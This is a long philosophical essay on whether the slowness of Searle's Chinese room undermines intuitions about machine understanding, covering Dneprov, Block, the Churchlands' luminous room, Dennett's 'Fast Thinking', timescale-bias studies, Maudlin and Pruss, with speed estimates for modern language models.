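The earliest is in "The Game", a 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov, which appears in English in hardproblem.ru's *A Russian Chinese Room story antedating Searle's 1980 discussion* (2018). Fourteen hundred young mathematicians sit in a Moscow stadium and pass binary numbers to their neighbours, following rules that mean nothing to them. Their professor later reveals that they have imitated a Soviet computer, the Ural, and translated a sentence into Russian from Portuguese, which none of them knows. One word came out as gibberish because a student had gone home early. The professor uses the game to argue that machines cannot think, since thinking is "a higher form of motion of living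 matter". A delegate makes what was later called the systems reply, objecting that no single neuron has thoughts either.

In the fictional story, the game lasts about four hours and the narrator handles about 75 numbers. If that is typical, the 1,400 people perform roughly 100,000 operations, which would take one man 12 days at ten seconds each. The crowd is only about 70 times as fast as one man because its members spend most of the game waiting for a number to arrive. The professor admits that harder problems would take his living machine much longer. If the crowd ran Kimi instead, and the sentence and its translation came to 30 tokens, they would need about 1,400 years even if nobody had to wait.

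In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block imagined using the whole population of China to realise a human mind. *Functionalism and qualia*, a set of course notes, quotes his proposal, in which the government agrees to do this for an hour and gives each of a billion people a two-way radio. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, people phone everyone on their lists whenever their own phones ring, so the pattern of calls matches the pattern of firing in a brain that is in pain. Block was arguing against functionalism, which seems to imply that the nation would be in pain even if none of its citizens was. He thought that under functionalism too many things would count as having minds. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a billion people would need 116 days to simulate each second of its activity, and about 1,100 years to simulate Block's hour.

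Paul and Patricia Churchland objected that a billion people were far too few, and that an adequate model of the mind's complexity would need at least 10^30,000,000 (Sayan, 1987, *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*). The number is so large because the functionalism that Block attacked describes a mind by a table of its possible overall states, and the number of states grows very quickly as a system gains parts. A hundred million on-off switches have about that many combinations. Far fewer people are needed if they stand for the parts of a brain instead of its overall states.

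The inventor Ray Kurzweil took that approach in 2002, with the opposite aim from Dneprov and Block. Replying to Searle, he enlarged the room to hold "a hundred trillion people simulating a Chinese Brain", about one person for each synapse on the lower count. Kurzweil thought that this system would certainly know Chinese, and asked who could say that it was not conscious. With 10¹⁴ people, each would need to perform only ten operations for each second of brain activity. That suggests the room would take 100 seconds to simulate one second, a run speed of 0.01.

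But even 100 seconds is too optimistic, because some operations have to wait for others. Suppose the simulation advances in steps of a millisecond, each using the results of the one before. Simulating a second of brain activity then takes a thousand steps. Each step includes at least one ten-second operation, so the simulation takes at least 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, however many people help. Passing messages adds more time. If eight billion people needed an hour to exchange their results after every step, they would spend about six weeks on messages and about two weeks on arithmetic.

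The language model has the same problem. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, and each needs the output of the previous one, so even a single operation per layer would take more than 15 minutes a token. Eight billion people could do all the arithmetic for a token in four and a half minutes if they could divide it equally and all work at the same time.

### Could so slow a room pass the test?

The Chinese room would take far longer than a human lifetime to answer even a simple question, such as what its favourite colour is. Searle's assumption that nobody outside can tell its answers from a native speaker's is therefore plainly false in a live conversation. The room could pass only a test in which the judge reads a finished transcript without times on it, and even then it would do badly on questions about the current time, because its answers would be out of date.

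The scenario also requires a man who lives far longer than any human. If he worked for fifty years without a break, he would complete about 160 million operations, less than a thousandth of the work for one token of Kimi's output. Nobody would expect him to have learned any Chinese from that, whether strong AI is true or false. Searle asks what the man himself would understand after running the whole program, so the same man has to survive to the end. Searle's answer to the systems reply requires still more of the man, who has to memorise everything and walk out of the room. At one number a second, he would take about 89,000 years just to read Kimi's parameters once.

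So Searle has to treat time as unlimited. He is entitled to do this when arguing against strong AI, because the thesis covers *any* system that runs the right program, however slowly. Searle's critics make the same idealisation. Dennett, for example, argues that a richly connected nervous system could exist in only two dimensions "in principle (that is, if time were no object)".

A defender of strong AI could require the computer to answer within a time limit. Dennett quotes a formulation of Searle's in which the computer must have "the right inputs and outputs", and an answer that arrives a million years late is arguably not the right output. Dennett also thinks a mind must be fast, because it has to control a body in real time. But anyone who adds this requirement concedes that the program is not enough by itself, which is what Searle set out to show.

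A deadline would not get rid of the thought experiment either, because Searle could imagine a faster man. To produce four tokens a second with Kimi, the man would have to perform about 830 billion operations a second. This is no more realistic than living for a million years, but the room would pass a live test, and Searle would still say that the man was matching shapes and understood no Chinese. A critic who wants to base a stronger objection on the slowness therefore has to argue either that time matters to minds themselves, or that nobody should trust their intuitions about such a man.

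## Does the room's slowness make our intuition about it unreliable?

One version of the speed reply is that the room's slowness makes our intuition about it unreliable. When we picture a man shuffling paper for millions of years, we feel sure that nothing there understands Chinese. On this view, that feeling comes from the limits of our imagination and is no evidence about the room. A defender of strong AI can use this reply without giving anything up, because it doesn't require a mind to run at a particular speed or add any other physical requirement to the program.

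### The luminous room

Paul and Patricia Churchland, in *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), made up a bad argument about light that copies Searle's argument about minds. It has three axioms:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves neither constitute luminance nor suffice for it.

The conclusion is that electricity and magnetism neither constitute light nor suffice for it.

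Suppose a critic had argued that forces alone cannot produce light, soon after the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. To support this claim, the critic describes a man in a dark room who pumps a bar magnet up and down. On Maxwell's theory, the moving magnet sends out electromagnetic waves, so the room ought to be luminous. But it is pitch black, and the critic finds it inconceivable that moving forces around could ever light it. Maxwell was right about light, so the critic's argument must fail somewhere, and Searle's argument has the same form.

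The room is dark because the man is far too slow. Electromagnetic waves travel through empty space at about 3 × 10⁸ metres a second, and their wavelength depends on how often the source oscillates:

wavelength = speed of light ÷ frequency

A magnet pumped up and down once a second produces electromagnetic waves with a wavelength of 3 × 10⁸ metres, about three-quarters of the distance to the Moon. Visible light has a wavelength near 6 × 10⁻⁷ metres and a frequency near 5 × 10¹⁴ cycles a second, so the man would have to pump about 5 × 10¹⁴ times faster to produce it. The Churchlands round this figure to 10¹⁵.

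His waves would also be extremely weak. The Churchlands let him use a charged object instead of a magnet, which makes the calculation easier. If he moves a ball with a charge of a millionth of a coulomb ten centimetres either side of centre once a second, the standard formula for an oscillating charge gives a radiated power of about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ watts. At that rate, he would take about six years to radiate as much energy as a single photon of visible light.

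In the Churchlands' story, Maxwell could point out that the frequency is absurdly low. The critic would answer that frequency is irrelevant, since the room already contains everything Maxwell's own theory requires for light. Maxwell could also insist that the room really is full of light too feeble to see, but an audience in the 1860s would have laughed at him. The Churchlands think he should instead say that the third axiom begs the question and that the experiment shows nothing about the nature of light, which only further research could settle.

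They also cite real failures of imagination. Bishop Berkeley could not understand how waves in the air could be sound, and Goethe could not conceive of small particles being light. Even in the twentieth century, some people could not imagine how lifeless matter, however organised, could amount to life.

### What the analogy leaves open

The Churchlands agree with Searle that the Chinese room does not understand Chinese, and they do not believe that a fast enough room would, although it would be natural to read the luminous room that way. They object only to his claim to know that no symbol-manipulating machine could ever understand. They mention the complaint about slowness as tempting, then give Searle's answer that speed is "strictly irrelevant" because a slow thinker should still be a real thinker. Searle does not use those words in his own article in the same issue, but the point follows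 from his view that one man with a rule book can compute whatever a parallel machine can.

The Churchlands object to the room's design. They think a machine that follows rules for symbols one at a time has the wrong architecture for a mind, and that a network of simple units working in parallel has better prospects, even if the units are people. If each person stood in for a neuron or a connection, the network would need at least 10¹⁴ people, more than the populations of 10,000 Earths. The Churchlands say the result might be "a large, slow, oddly made but still functional brain", and that we should assume by default that it would think. So the Churchlands, who invented the luminous room, do not think that slowness prevents thought.

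The analogy is also incomplete because we have no theory of understanding comparable to Maxwell's theory of light. Maxwell's theory describes the waves that the slow magnet produces, and we know that we can't see them because the eye responds only to a narrow band of frequencies. In the Chinese room, we rely on the man's sense that the symbols mean nothing to him, or on the reader's sense that paper and ink cannot understand. We don't know whether either would detect understanding if it were there. The luminous room therefore shows that an argument of Searle's form can fail, but to show that Searle's own argument fails, the Churchlands would need some reason to think that we can't detect slow understanding, just as we can't see slow waves.

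### Are symbols like magnets?

Searle replied in his own article that arguments from analogy are weak until somebody shows that the two cases are alike, and that light and symbols are not. He called the explanation of light "a causal story right down to the ground", because electromagnetic radiation has physical effects that physicists could investigate. Symbols as such have no physical powers, he argued, so research could not reveal any. If the Churchlands meant the physics of the machine that runs the program, Searle accepted the analogy but said it no longer helped strong AI.

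Frequency illustrates the difficulty. The man's room is dark because the frequency of the waves is too low, and frequency is a physical property of a kind that a program does not have.

However, Searle again overlooks the causal pattern that chips and neurons could share. Researchers might discover surprising things about such patterns, as they did about electromagnetic waves. Searle's reply works well against the idea that marks on paper have hidden powers, but much less well against the idea that a working system has them.

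Searle also complains that the Churchlands have misunderstood strong AI by treating it as a hypothesis that might turn out to be true. As he defines it, strong AI says that anything running the right program *must* think, because there is nothing more to thinking than that. This is a fair account of his definition, but it doesn't refute their analogy with light, because a claim about what must be true can start as a hypothesis. If light is electromagnetic radiation, then any radiation of the right frequency must be light, but physicists still needed evidence to find that out.

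The more Searle's case rests on intuition, the more the speed reply can achieve. In 1980 Searle found it "quite obvious" that he would not understand a word of the Chinese stories. Ten years later he wrote that his argument had "nothing to do with common sense" and that its third axiom was a logical truth. His chess and stock-market example does not depend on speed, since shuffling the symbols faster would not favour one meaning over the others. But he also wrote that the Chinese room had demonstrated the third axiom, and anyone persuaded by the picture of the man in the room has reason to ask whether a faster room would have persuaded them too.

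### Turning up the speed

The psychologist Steven Pinker puts more weight on speed than the Churchlands do. In *How the Mind Works* (1997), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compares the Chinese room to the slow magnet and writes that Searle has slowed the mental computations down until we "no longer think of it as understanding". He thinks this is partly a fact about English, because people are reluctant to use the word "understand" unless certain stereotypical conditions hold, and understanding is ordinarily quick. He thinks nothing of scientific importance depends on whether we apply the word to the room.

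Facts about the word can support either side, though. The psychologist Howard Gardner also thought the dispute depended on how far one could stretch the word "understand", and he concluded that Searle was right because applying it to the room stretched it too far. Pinker's explanation does have the advantage of making a prediction. If slowness puts people off, they should be more willing to say that the room understands when it answers quickly.

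Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett proposed a way to try this out. In a commentary on Searle's 1980 article, which they reprinted in their book *The Mind's I* (1981), they describe the Chinese room as one setting of a machine for generating thought experiments. The machine has five knobs, and the fifth controls how fast the worker, whom they call a demon, carries out the simulation. The table shows three of the settings they discuss.

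| Knob | Chinese room | Haugeland's demon | Enlarged brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Paper and symbols | Neurons and chemicals | Neurons and chemicals |
| Level of detail | Concepts and ideas | Firing of neurons | Firing of neurons |
| Size | A room | A brain | The Earth |
| Demon | Human-sized | Tiny | Human-sized |
| Speed | One operation every few seconds | Fast enough to keep up with a brain | A reasonable speed for a human |

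The middle setting comes from the philosopher John Haugeland. A woman's neurons can no longer pass chemical signals to one another. Whenever a neuron would have released its chemicals, a tiny demon in her brain tickles the next neuron in the right way, and she goes on talking as before. Haugeland asked Searle whether she still thinks. Searle answered that she does, because her neurons still have the right causal powers and "just need some help from the demon".

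Hofstadter and Dennett find this surprising, because here Searle listens to the woman and ignores the demon, whereas in the Chinese room he listens to the man and ignores the Chinese speaker the man is simulating. They then imagine enlarging her brain to the size of the Earth and slowing the demon to a human pace, and suggest that anyone who believed the woman before should still believe her.

The example is less damaging to Searle than they think. All five knobs move between the Chinese room and Haugeland's demon, so we can't tell from a change of verdict which one mattered. Searle says that the material mattered to him, because the woman has real neurons. He could say the same about the enlarged brain if its neurons kept their powers. His verdicts would then depend on the material and not on speed, as his theory requires. A fair test of the speed reply would turn up only the fifth knob,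 speed, and leave the Chinese room's other settings alone.

The fast demon is no easier to picture than the slow man. At the firing rate in the standard model of cortex, the demon would have to pass on at least 2.5 × 10¹⁴ signals a second, which leaves at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds for each. Light travels about a thousandth of a millimetre in that time, so the demon could not get from one part of the brain to another without moving faster than light.

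Hofstadter and Dennett argue more convincingly that we naturally put ourselves in the man's place, because he is about our size, speaks our language and works at about our speed. The simulated Chinese speaker, whom they imagine as a woman, gives perhaps one answer a century, in symbols we can't read, so from the man's place she hardly seems to exist.

### Do people see less mind in slow things?

*Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (Morewedge, Preston and Wegner, 2007) reports four studies of a related idea, Dennett's suggestion that people most readily see minds in things that move at about human speed.

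In the first study, 240 people in three groups rated animals, plants and a rock on how fast each one moved and how much of a mind it seemed to have. The more a thing's speed differed from a human's, the less of a mind people attributed to it, with average correlations between −0.44 and −0.63. An animal's brain weight did not predict the ratings. But people know more about dogs and sloths than how fast they move, so the other studies varied speed directly.

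In the second study, 63 students watched films of robots, animated shapes and toy figures at different speeds. The slow versions ran at 7% to 45% of the medium speed, and the fast ones at 2.5 to 8 times the medium speed. Students gave the highest ratings for consciousness, intention, thought and intelligence at the medium speed, which matched a human walking pace. Speed accounted for about 15% of the relevant variation in the ratings. In the third study, 49 students rated pedestrians who walked at about 0.5, 1 or 1.5 times the usual pace, and speed accounted for about 26%.

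In the last study, 94 students each watched one of three versions of a film in which a purple blob oozed down a street, eating objects. The blob always moved at the same speed, but the people in the background moved at its pace, at a third of its pace or more than three times as fast. The students attributed the most mind to the blob when the people matched its pace, so speed relative to humans seems to matter. But the effect was small, explaining about 4% of the variation, and was only borderline statistically significant.

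Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014), in *Timescale Halo*, used the films of pedestrians again in two studies, of 51 and 96 students, and asked about bad traits as well as good ones. The students again rated people walking at an average speed higher than slow or fast walkers on traits such as rationality and warmth, but they rated them lower on deceptiveness and irritability. Scheming takes at least as much mind as being helpful, so the students apparently liked average walkers more rather than seeing more mind in them. The researchers found that this general liking explained part of the effect. The smaller study also asked how capable each walker was of being conscious, and the average ratings out of 7 were nearly identical, at 5.16 for slow walkers, 5.24 for average ones and 5.22 for fast ones. People presumably take it for granted that every pedestrian is conscious, so speed might matter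 more when they judge something unfamiliar, such as a robot or a blob, which these studies did not test.

These results give the speed reply only weak support. They concern how quickly things move, and no participant judged how quickly something thinks or answers. The slowest films ran at 7% of normal speed, whereas the man simulating a brain runs at closer to 10⁻¹⁶ of normal speed. People's feelings about a slow robot may not carry over to a system that takes longer than a human lifetime to produce a word.

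It is also unclear which judgements the bias distorts. The toys and the blob had no minds at any speed, so the students who saw them move at human speed, and who saw the most mind in them, were the furthest from the truth. If this carries over to conversation, it is a reason to distrust our impression that a quick chatbot understands us, as well as our impression that a slow room doesn't. People also saw less mind in things that moved too fast, so a brain simulation at a run speed of 1,000 might seem as mindless as one at a run speed of a thousandth.

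But the studies do fit Hofstadter and Dennett's remark about whose side we take. The man turns pages and writes at an ordinary human pace, while the system barely changes in his lifetime. If people look for minds in things that move at human speed, they will find one in the man and overlook any the system has.

Experiments on the Chinese room itself are rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that Christian Kaernbach (2005) tested the idea that running the program creates a second, virtual mind, and reported negative results. Nobody appears to have tested Pinker's prediction directly. Researchers could do so by giving different people the same description of the room, changing only how long it takes to answer, and asking whether the man understands Chinese and whether anything else does.

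### The room at full speed

We can imagine the room answering as fast as a Chinese speaker and see whether our intuitions change. The intuition that the man does not understand hardly changes, since a man who matches shapes a trillion times faster is still matching shapes. But the intuition that the whole system does not understand may well weaken, because someone who had spent an evening in quick, funny conversation with the room would find it harder to dismiss than a room that had not yet finished its first word.

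Searle extends his conclusion from the man to the whole system by having the man memorise the rules and do everything in his head. That step doesn't depend on speed. A critic who rejects it has to argue that we can't infer anything about the system from the man's ignorance, and with a good argument for that, the room's slowness adds little to the critic's case.

The pseudonymous blogger Zinbiel reaches a similar view in *Searle's Inside Man*. Zinbiel thinks Searle's argument has no merit, but doubts that speed is decisive. When the man in the room asks himself whether he has understood anything, he answers with his own brain, without consulting the program. Speeding up his calculations would not connect them any better to the rest of his thinking. If he also forgot things proportionally faster, he would still have lost nearly all the earlier steps by the time he reached the later ones. Zinbiel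 compares the man to somebody reviewing a film after watching it one pixel at a time.

Zinbiel also imagines a man with brain damage who follows rules reliably but remembers only the last one. The room would give the same answers, yet nobody would trust this man's opinion of what it understood. An ordinary man is in the same position to a lesser degree, because he cannot hold billions of numbers in mind and see how they are related. This is a better objection than slowness because it applies at any speed. It shows that the man's opinion is unreliable, but that is not evidence that the room understands anything.

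The program's size may matter more than its speed. Hofstadter and Dennett accuse Searle of sleight of hand. He begins with programs like Schank's, which a person could work through by hand in days, weeks or months of tedious work, and then moves without comment to one that could pass the Turing test. That program might fill billions of pages, and Hofstadter and Dennett think nearly all of the understanding would be in those pages rather than in the man. The room is slow because the program is so large. If we misjudge the room because we cannot picture anything so complicated, imagining it running faster won't help. The luminous room doesn't address this problem, since the man with the magnet has a simple job and only the frequency is too low.

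Language models now hold conversations in Chinese in real time, so nobody has to imagine the fast version any more. Zinbiel thinks they understand much more than the programs of Searle's day did, though not very deeply, while others cite the Chinese room to argue that they understand nothing. Seeing these programs run at full speed has not resolved the disagreement, which suggests that slowness was never its main source.

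Even if the speed reply succeeds completely, it only removes a reason to believe Searle's third axiom. Maxwell supported his theory by calculating how fast electromagnetic waves should travel and finding that the answer matched the measured speed of light, not by explaining why a man with a magnet fails to light up a room. Computational functionalists have no comparable match between computation and understanding.

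### Has Searle left out too much?

In *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, the computer scientist Robert Damper thinks the argument has lasted so long because it is vague. He accuses Searle of a fallacy that the philosopher Roy Sorensen calls undersupposing, in which the designer of a thought experiment gives too few details. The audience fills in the rest without noticing, and people who have filled it in differently then argue as though they had the same case in mind.

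Damper's examples are mostly about the program. Searle does not explain how it stores knowledge of the world or how it deals with a question like "what was the question that I asked just before the last one?" He could not have, because when Damper was writing nobody knew how to build a program that would pass the Turing test. Damper anticipates that Searle could answer that this was a problem for the people who claimed such programs would understand, but he still thinks Searle should either specify the program or admit that he can't.

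Readers also make different assumptions about how fast the man works. According to Damper, Hofstadter first objected that the man would need unimaginable speed and power to pass the Turing test, and that Searle was asking us to identify with a non-human while passing it off as a human. A year later, in his book with Dennett, Hofstadter objected that the room was absurdly slow, because a man working at an ordinary human pace would produce one answer a century. Each objection fits a different version of the story, and Searle never said which one he intended.

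The philosopher John Preston, who co-edited a book of essays on the room, treats such objections as misunderstandings. He thinks it makes no difference in principle that the man would have to work at an unimaginable speed. He compares the case to Einstein's question about what we would observe if we rode on the front of a beam of light, which nobody rejects on the grounds that we can't do it. Damper answers that physicists can use an established theory to work out what would follow in such a case, while philosophers of mind have no such theory. Searle claims to know what it would be like to be the man and expects his readers to know it too, but Damper thinks this is as far beyond us as knowing what it is like to be a bat.

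Damper is right that we can't imagine the man's life in any detail, particularly once he has memorised the program. But Searle needs to know only whether the man could say what the Chinese word for hamburger means. Damper doubts even this. He learned his multiplication tables by rote as a child, and felt that he understood multiplication better the more he used them. He admits that a child has a teacher and real problems to solve, whereas the man doesn't know that he is answering questions. It is hard to see how practice would help the man, however quickly he worked, without any link between the symbols and the things they stand for.

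Language models have since supplied many of the details that Damper found missing. We could now give the man a particular program, with every number written out, and tell him which sums to do. Both sides would accept that he did not understand the conversation, but they would still disagree about whether anything else did.

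## Could a mind run a million times too slowly and still be a mind?

Pinker thought the room's slowness misleads us. In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett goes further and claims that a system running the right program far too slowly really would lack something that a fast one had. Speed would then be part of what makes something a mind. This is plausible for intelligence, but much less so for understanding or consciousness.

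### Two claims about brains

Dennett thinks many people accept Searle's conclusion because they confuse it with a more defensible one. He labels the two S and D, after Searle and himself:

- **S:** No computer program could be enough by itself to produce what the brain's causal powers produce, namely mental states that are about something.
- **D:** Nobody could program an electronic digital computer to produce what the brain's causal powers produce, namely control of the swift, intelligent activity of a normal human being.

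S could be true however well a computer behaved, whereas a single sufficiently clever robot would refute D. Dennett considers S incoherent. He is not convinced of D, but he takes it seriously as a guess about engineering and thinks a believer in strong AI could accept it, since it might be true simply because no electronic computer can run the right program fast enough.

### From flat brains to clever molecules

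Dennett's defence of D begins with *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's 1884 story about intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world. A sceptic objected that such beings could not exist, because a brain needs rich connections. On a flat surface, wires joining even five points to one another must cross somewhere. But signals can take turns at a crossing, like cars at traffic lights, and the mathematician John Conway built a machine inside a two-dimensional world that can run any program. A flat brain could therefore compute whatever a solid one could, but its signals would spend a lot of time waiting.

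Speed matters because an animal has to work out what is happening around it in time to respond. Dennett concludes that only something three-dimensional could act as quickly and intelligently as a person.

Dennett then applies the same reasoning to computers that do one thing at a time. In principle they can do whatever a parallel machine can, but he thinks they would take too long to recognise patterns and search memory, even if their signals travelled at the speed of light between microscopic parts. The brain has millions of channels working at once, and a machine as quick as a person would probably need something similar.

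It still wouldn't need living tissue, since signals travel much faster in electronics than along nerves. Dennett then speculates that each neuron might itself be a tiny computer that uses enzymes and other large molecules to determine when to fire. A chip simulating the neuron would have to simulate those molecules with parts that are larger and might be slower, so it might not keep up with the neuron despite having faster signals.

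The biologist Jacques Monod had written about the computing power of such molecules, but the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás told Dennett that neurons could not exploit it. A molecule's change of state is tiny compared with a neuron's spike, and spreading and amplifying its effect is so slow that it would use up all the time saved. Other neuroscientists were less sure, though none could suggest a faster route. Dennett calls the argument "inconclusive at best, and very likely forlorn".

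Even so, it describes an ordinary way biology could matter to a computational theory. A perfect simulation of the weather is useless as a forecast if it finishes after the storm. Dennett also imagines someone defending Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield because engineers could write the right control program, even though it would run a thousand times too slowly to intercept a missile.

### One program on two machines

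Dennett next compares two machines that run the same program, one about a million times more slowly than the other. The slow one might consist of beer cans tied together with string. In one sense they have the same abilities, because they compute the same function. But only the fast one can guide a body through the real world, and Dennett says that for this reason we may call it, but not the slow one, "literally a mind".

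If the fast machine reacts about as quickly as a person and brakes one second after a child runs into the road, the slow machine brakes eleven and a half days later.

Dennett does not think that a mind appears once a machine passes some critical number of steps a second. He means speed relative to the events that the machine has to deal with, which we can write as a ratio:

relative speed = time the situation allows ÷ time the machine needs

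If the driver has two seconds to brake, the fast machine has a relative speed of 2, and the slow one has a relative speed of two millionths. A machine with a relative speed below 1 brakes too late. But if everything on the road also happened a million times more slowly, the slow machine would have 23 days to brake, and its relative speed would also be 2.

Dennett wonders whether slowing down the outside world makes sense. For a simulated brain it does, because the same computer can simulate the brain's surroundings. A simulated driver on a simulated road brakes in time at any run speed, since the road slows down as much as the driver. Dennett's condition therefore rules out a slow simulation that has to control a robot in our world, but not the same simulation in a simulated world.

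A speed requirement goes beyond strong AI as Searle defines it. Dennett tries to avoid this by counting speed as part of the program, so that the "right program" must be able to run fast enough to deal with its inputs and outputs. It would be simpler to defend a different thesis, that the right program on any fast enough machine is sufficient for a mind. That thesis conflicts with biological naturalism as much as strong AI does, because it allows a mind to be made of anything quick enough.

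### Which causal powers matter?

Searle and Dennett both think the brain's causal powers matter, but they mean different powers. Dennett means the powers to guide a body through life by seeing, talking, deciding and so on. Searle separates these from what he calls the brain's "bottom-up" powers, which produce mental states. He thinks a robot could have everything it needed to function in the world and still be a "total zombie", with no mental states.

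Dennett objects that the causal powers Searle attributes to brains make no detectable difference. Searle grants that a device made of silicon chips might reproduce a brain's behaviour perfectly and in real time, and he calls it an empirical question whether the device would have a mind. But he also told Dennett that "control powers by themselves are irrelevant", so the device's behaviour could not answer the question. If surgeons opened Searle's head and found chips, he would know that chips can produce a mind, but nobody else would. Dennett says that, by the same standard, left-handed people might have brains that only mimic the behaviour of real minds, and asking them would not help us find out.

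This is a serious objection, but Dennett overstates it when he says that the powers have no effect on behaviour, "internal or external". Searle thinks they belong to the brain's biochemistry, which scientists can observe well enough to tell a neuron from a chip. It is harder to find out whether the difference matters to the mind.

In a 1999 review in The New York Review of Books, Searle suggested finding out how the brain causes consciousness and then building a machine with an equally effective mechanism, much as engineers built an artificial heart. Engineers can test an artificial heart by measuring how much blood it pumps, but Searle suggests no comparable measurement for an artificial brain, and he has ruled out relying on its behaviour.

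Searle replied to *Fast Thinking* in a 1995 exchange in The New York Review of Books. He accused Dennett of assuming that whatever behaves as if it had mental states must have them, which is the assumption the Chinese room challenges. In his article, Dennett had already said that he counts as behaviour every process that different observers could check, including what a person's gut or RNA does. This definition is much broader than behaviourism's usual one, but it doesn't fully answer Searle, since Dennett calls the fast machine a mind because of how well it can steer a body.

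Searle also complained that Dennett had misread an argument about meaning as an argument about consciousness. He wrote that the man in the room does not understand Chinese at all, consciously or unconsciously. Dennett had some excuse, since zombies are usually defined by their lack of consciousness.

### The bet on organic brains

Dennett was not convinced of D, but he was willing to bet on it. If he saw something moving about with the real-time cleverness of C-3PO, the talkative robot in *Star Wars*, he would bet a considerable sum that an organic brain was controlling it, from inside or remotely.

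Electronic hardware has become much faster since then. Sejnowski estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a hundred thousand times as many as the parallel computers of 1987, and suspected that matching it would require a technology such as optical computing. Over the previous 35 years, the computing speed available at a given price had risen a hundred thousandfold. At that rate, the same increase would happen again by 2022, the year Nvidia released the H100, an electronic chip that performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second.

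Conversation turned out to need fewer operations per second than Sejnowski's figure. At four tokens a second, roughly the pace of speech, Kimi K3.1 Pro performs about 830 billion operations a second, less than a thousandth of that figure. If it first had to write a thousand tokens of reasoning within two seconds, it would still need only about a tenth of the figure.

Dennett had explained how this might happen. AI researchers simplify, hoping that the behaviour they care about does not depend on every underlying detail. In his example, the designers of an action-planning program replace the whole visual system with a stand-in that can produce only 256 different reports. For conversation, simplification has worked so well that nobody needs to simulate neurons or enzymes.

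Electronic computers also guide bodies through the world. Driverless taxis carry passengers through city traffic, where a late decision is as bad as a wrong one. These cars count against D, but they don't refute the Chinese room argument, because Searle never denied that a computer could drive a car. The philosopher Paul Thagard disagreed, though, and wrote in 2013 that robotic cars had refuted the argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

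No single machine yet talks, moves and handles unfamiliar objects as well as a person does, so Dennett has not completely lost his bet. But computers already do part of what he doubted they could, and his main reason for doubt, that electronics might not be fast enough, now looks weak. Losing the bet would help his wider theory, because by his standard a computer that runs the right program fast enough to control a body literally has a mind.

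### One step every thousand years

Maudlin disagrees with Dennett about slowness. He imagines a computer that performs one step every thousand years. For 999 of those years its parts lie scattered far apart, and somebody assembles them only for the step. A program of a few million steps would take billions of years. The computation is the same, so if running the program is sufficient for a toothache, this process must involve a toothache too. Maudlin finds that "exceedingly odd", but sees no way to turn the oddness into a rational objection.

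Maudlin does not believe that running a program is enough to produce a toothache. His reason is Olympia, an imagined machine that does almost nothing while running a program. He thinks slowness adds nothing to the case.

The gaps in the process may be a bigger problem than its slowness. Maudlin holds that what someone experiences at a given time depends on physical activity at that time. If the toothache continues during the 999 years when the machine is in pieces, it continues without the relevant activity. If it stops, it occurs only one step at a time, centuries apart, and it is hard to believe that a single step of a program hurts.

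A computational functionalist can reply that the pain belongs to the whole series of steps. The sufferer would not notice the gaps between steps, because they don't change the program's state. This is a reasonable reply, but it makes it harder to say when the pain occurs. Maudlin assumes we can say that Sam had a toothache at 12:05, but on this reply there may be no answer to whether the machine is in pain in a given century.

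Some stories about slow computers seem absurd for reasons other than speed. Pruss (2024), in *Computation*, describes a tank of black and white paint that is stirred forever according to fixed laws. Very occasionally, the swirls form a picture of one step of a computation. With the right stirring, the first step appears after some number of years n, the second after 2n years, and so on to the end of the program. Each picture depends causally on the one before, with millennia of meaningless swirls in between.

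Intuitively, the tank is not running the program. Pruss says this is because the process is so fragile. Moving a few particles of paint, too slightly for anyone to see, would probably ruin every later picture. A real computer tolerates small changes in voltage and responds to large ones in an orderly way. Maudlin's machine could be as robust as any other computer while it is in one piece, so Pruss's objection to the tank does not obviously apply to it.

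Requiring robustness is awkward, though. Pruss also imagines someone watching a computer work out ten thousand digits of π, ready to blow it up if it departs at all from a precise plan. It never does. But with the watcher there, the computer would no longer carry on properly after a small disturbance, so if computing requires robustness, the watcher seems to have stopped it from computing without touching it.

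The computer scientist Marvin Minsky, whom Maudlin quotes, suggested that the man in the room and the program he runs might each have their own experiences, "perhaps along different time scales". This makes a very slow mind easier to picture. If the man simulates a Chinese speaker's brain by hand, at 10⁻¹⁶ of its normal speed, he gets through about 0.16 microseconds of the speaker's life in fifty years. He would need some 320,000 years to simulate a single neuron's spike, which lasts about a millisecond. If the speaker has any experiences, the man will die long before one of them is over, so he could hardly be expected to notice it. This is another reason not to rely on his testimony, though it is no evidence that the speaker has experiences.

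### A life in one turn of a crank

Pruss's perfectly rigid gears are the opposite extreme, carrying out a lifetime's computation in a single turn of a crank. If only the order of the states matters, a toothache could last billions of years in Maudlin's machine and take no time in the gears.

In a comment on Pruss's post, a reader named Brian made the problem more concrete. His example is a day of experience that begins with a sensation of red and ends with a sensation of green. Surely anyone who had exactly that day would have the green sensation after the red one. But in the gears, the computations for red and green happen at the same time. If the computational theory is true, someone could have that same day without the green coming later, and Brian thinks this is a reason to reject the theory.

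Pruss is less certain, because the order of causes inside the machine might amount to an internal time. But he gives an example that is hard to reconcile with this idea. Alice, a conscious computer, thinks about calculus for four days. An operator then backs up her memory. She spends day five on the foundations of mathematics and day six on group theory. The operator then restores the backup, so on day seven she works on foundations again.

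Nothing in Alice's computation on day six causes her thoughts on day seven. Yet if day five was miserable for her, it would be rational for her to dread day seven by the end of day six. Her experiences therefore seem to have an order that does not come from the causal connections in her computation.

Another reader doubted that the gears could compute at all, since a real switch must lose some energy to settle into a new state. Pruss replied that the friction only had to be low enough for one turn of the crank to move every gear.

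A computational functionalist could avoid the problem by requiring the steps to happen one after another, as they do in Turing's machine. This very weak condition on time would exclude a computation that takes no time, but it would still allow Maudlin's billion-year toothache. So even if the gears are a good objection to the computational theory, they don't support Dennett's claim that a mind has to be fast.

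### Intelligence, understanding and consciousness

Part of the disagreement about speed comes from using "mind" for different things. In these arguments, Dennett is mainly concerned with intelligence, Searle with understanding, and Maudlin with consciousness.

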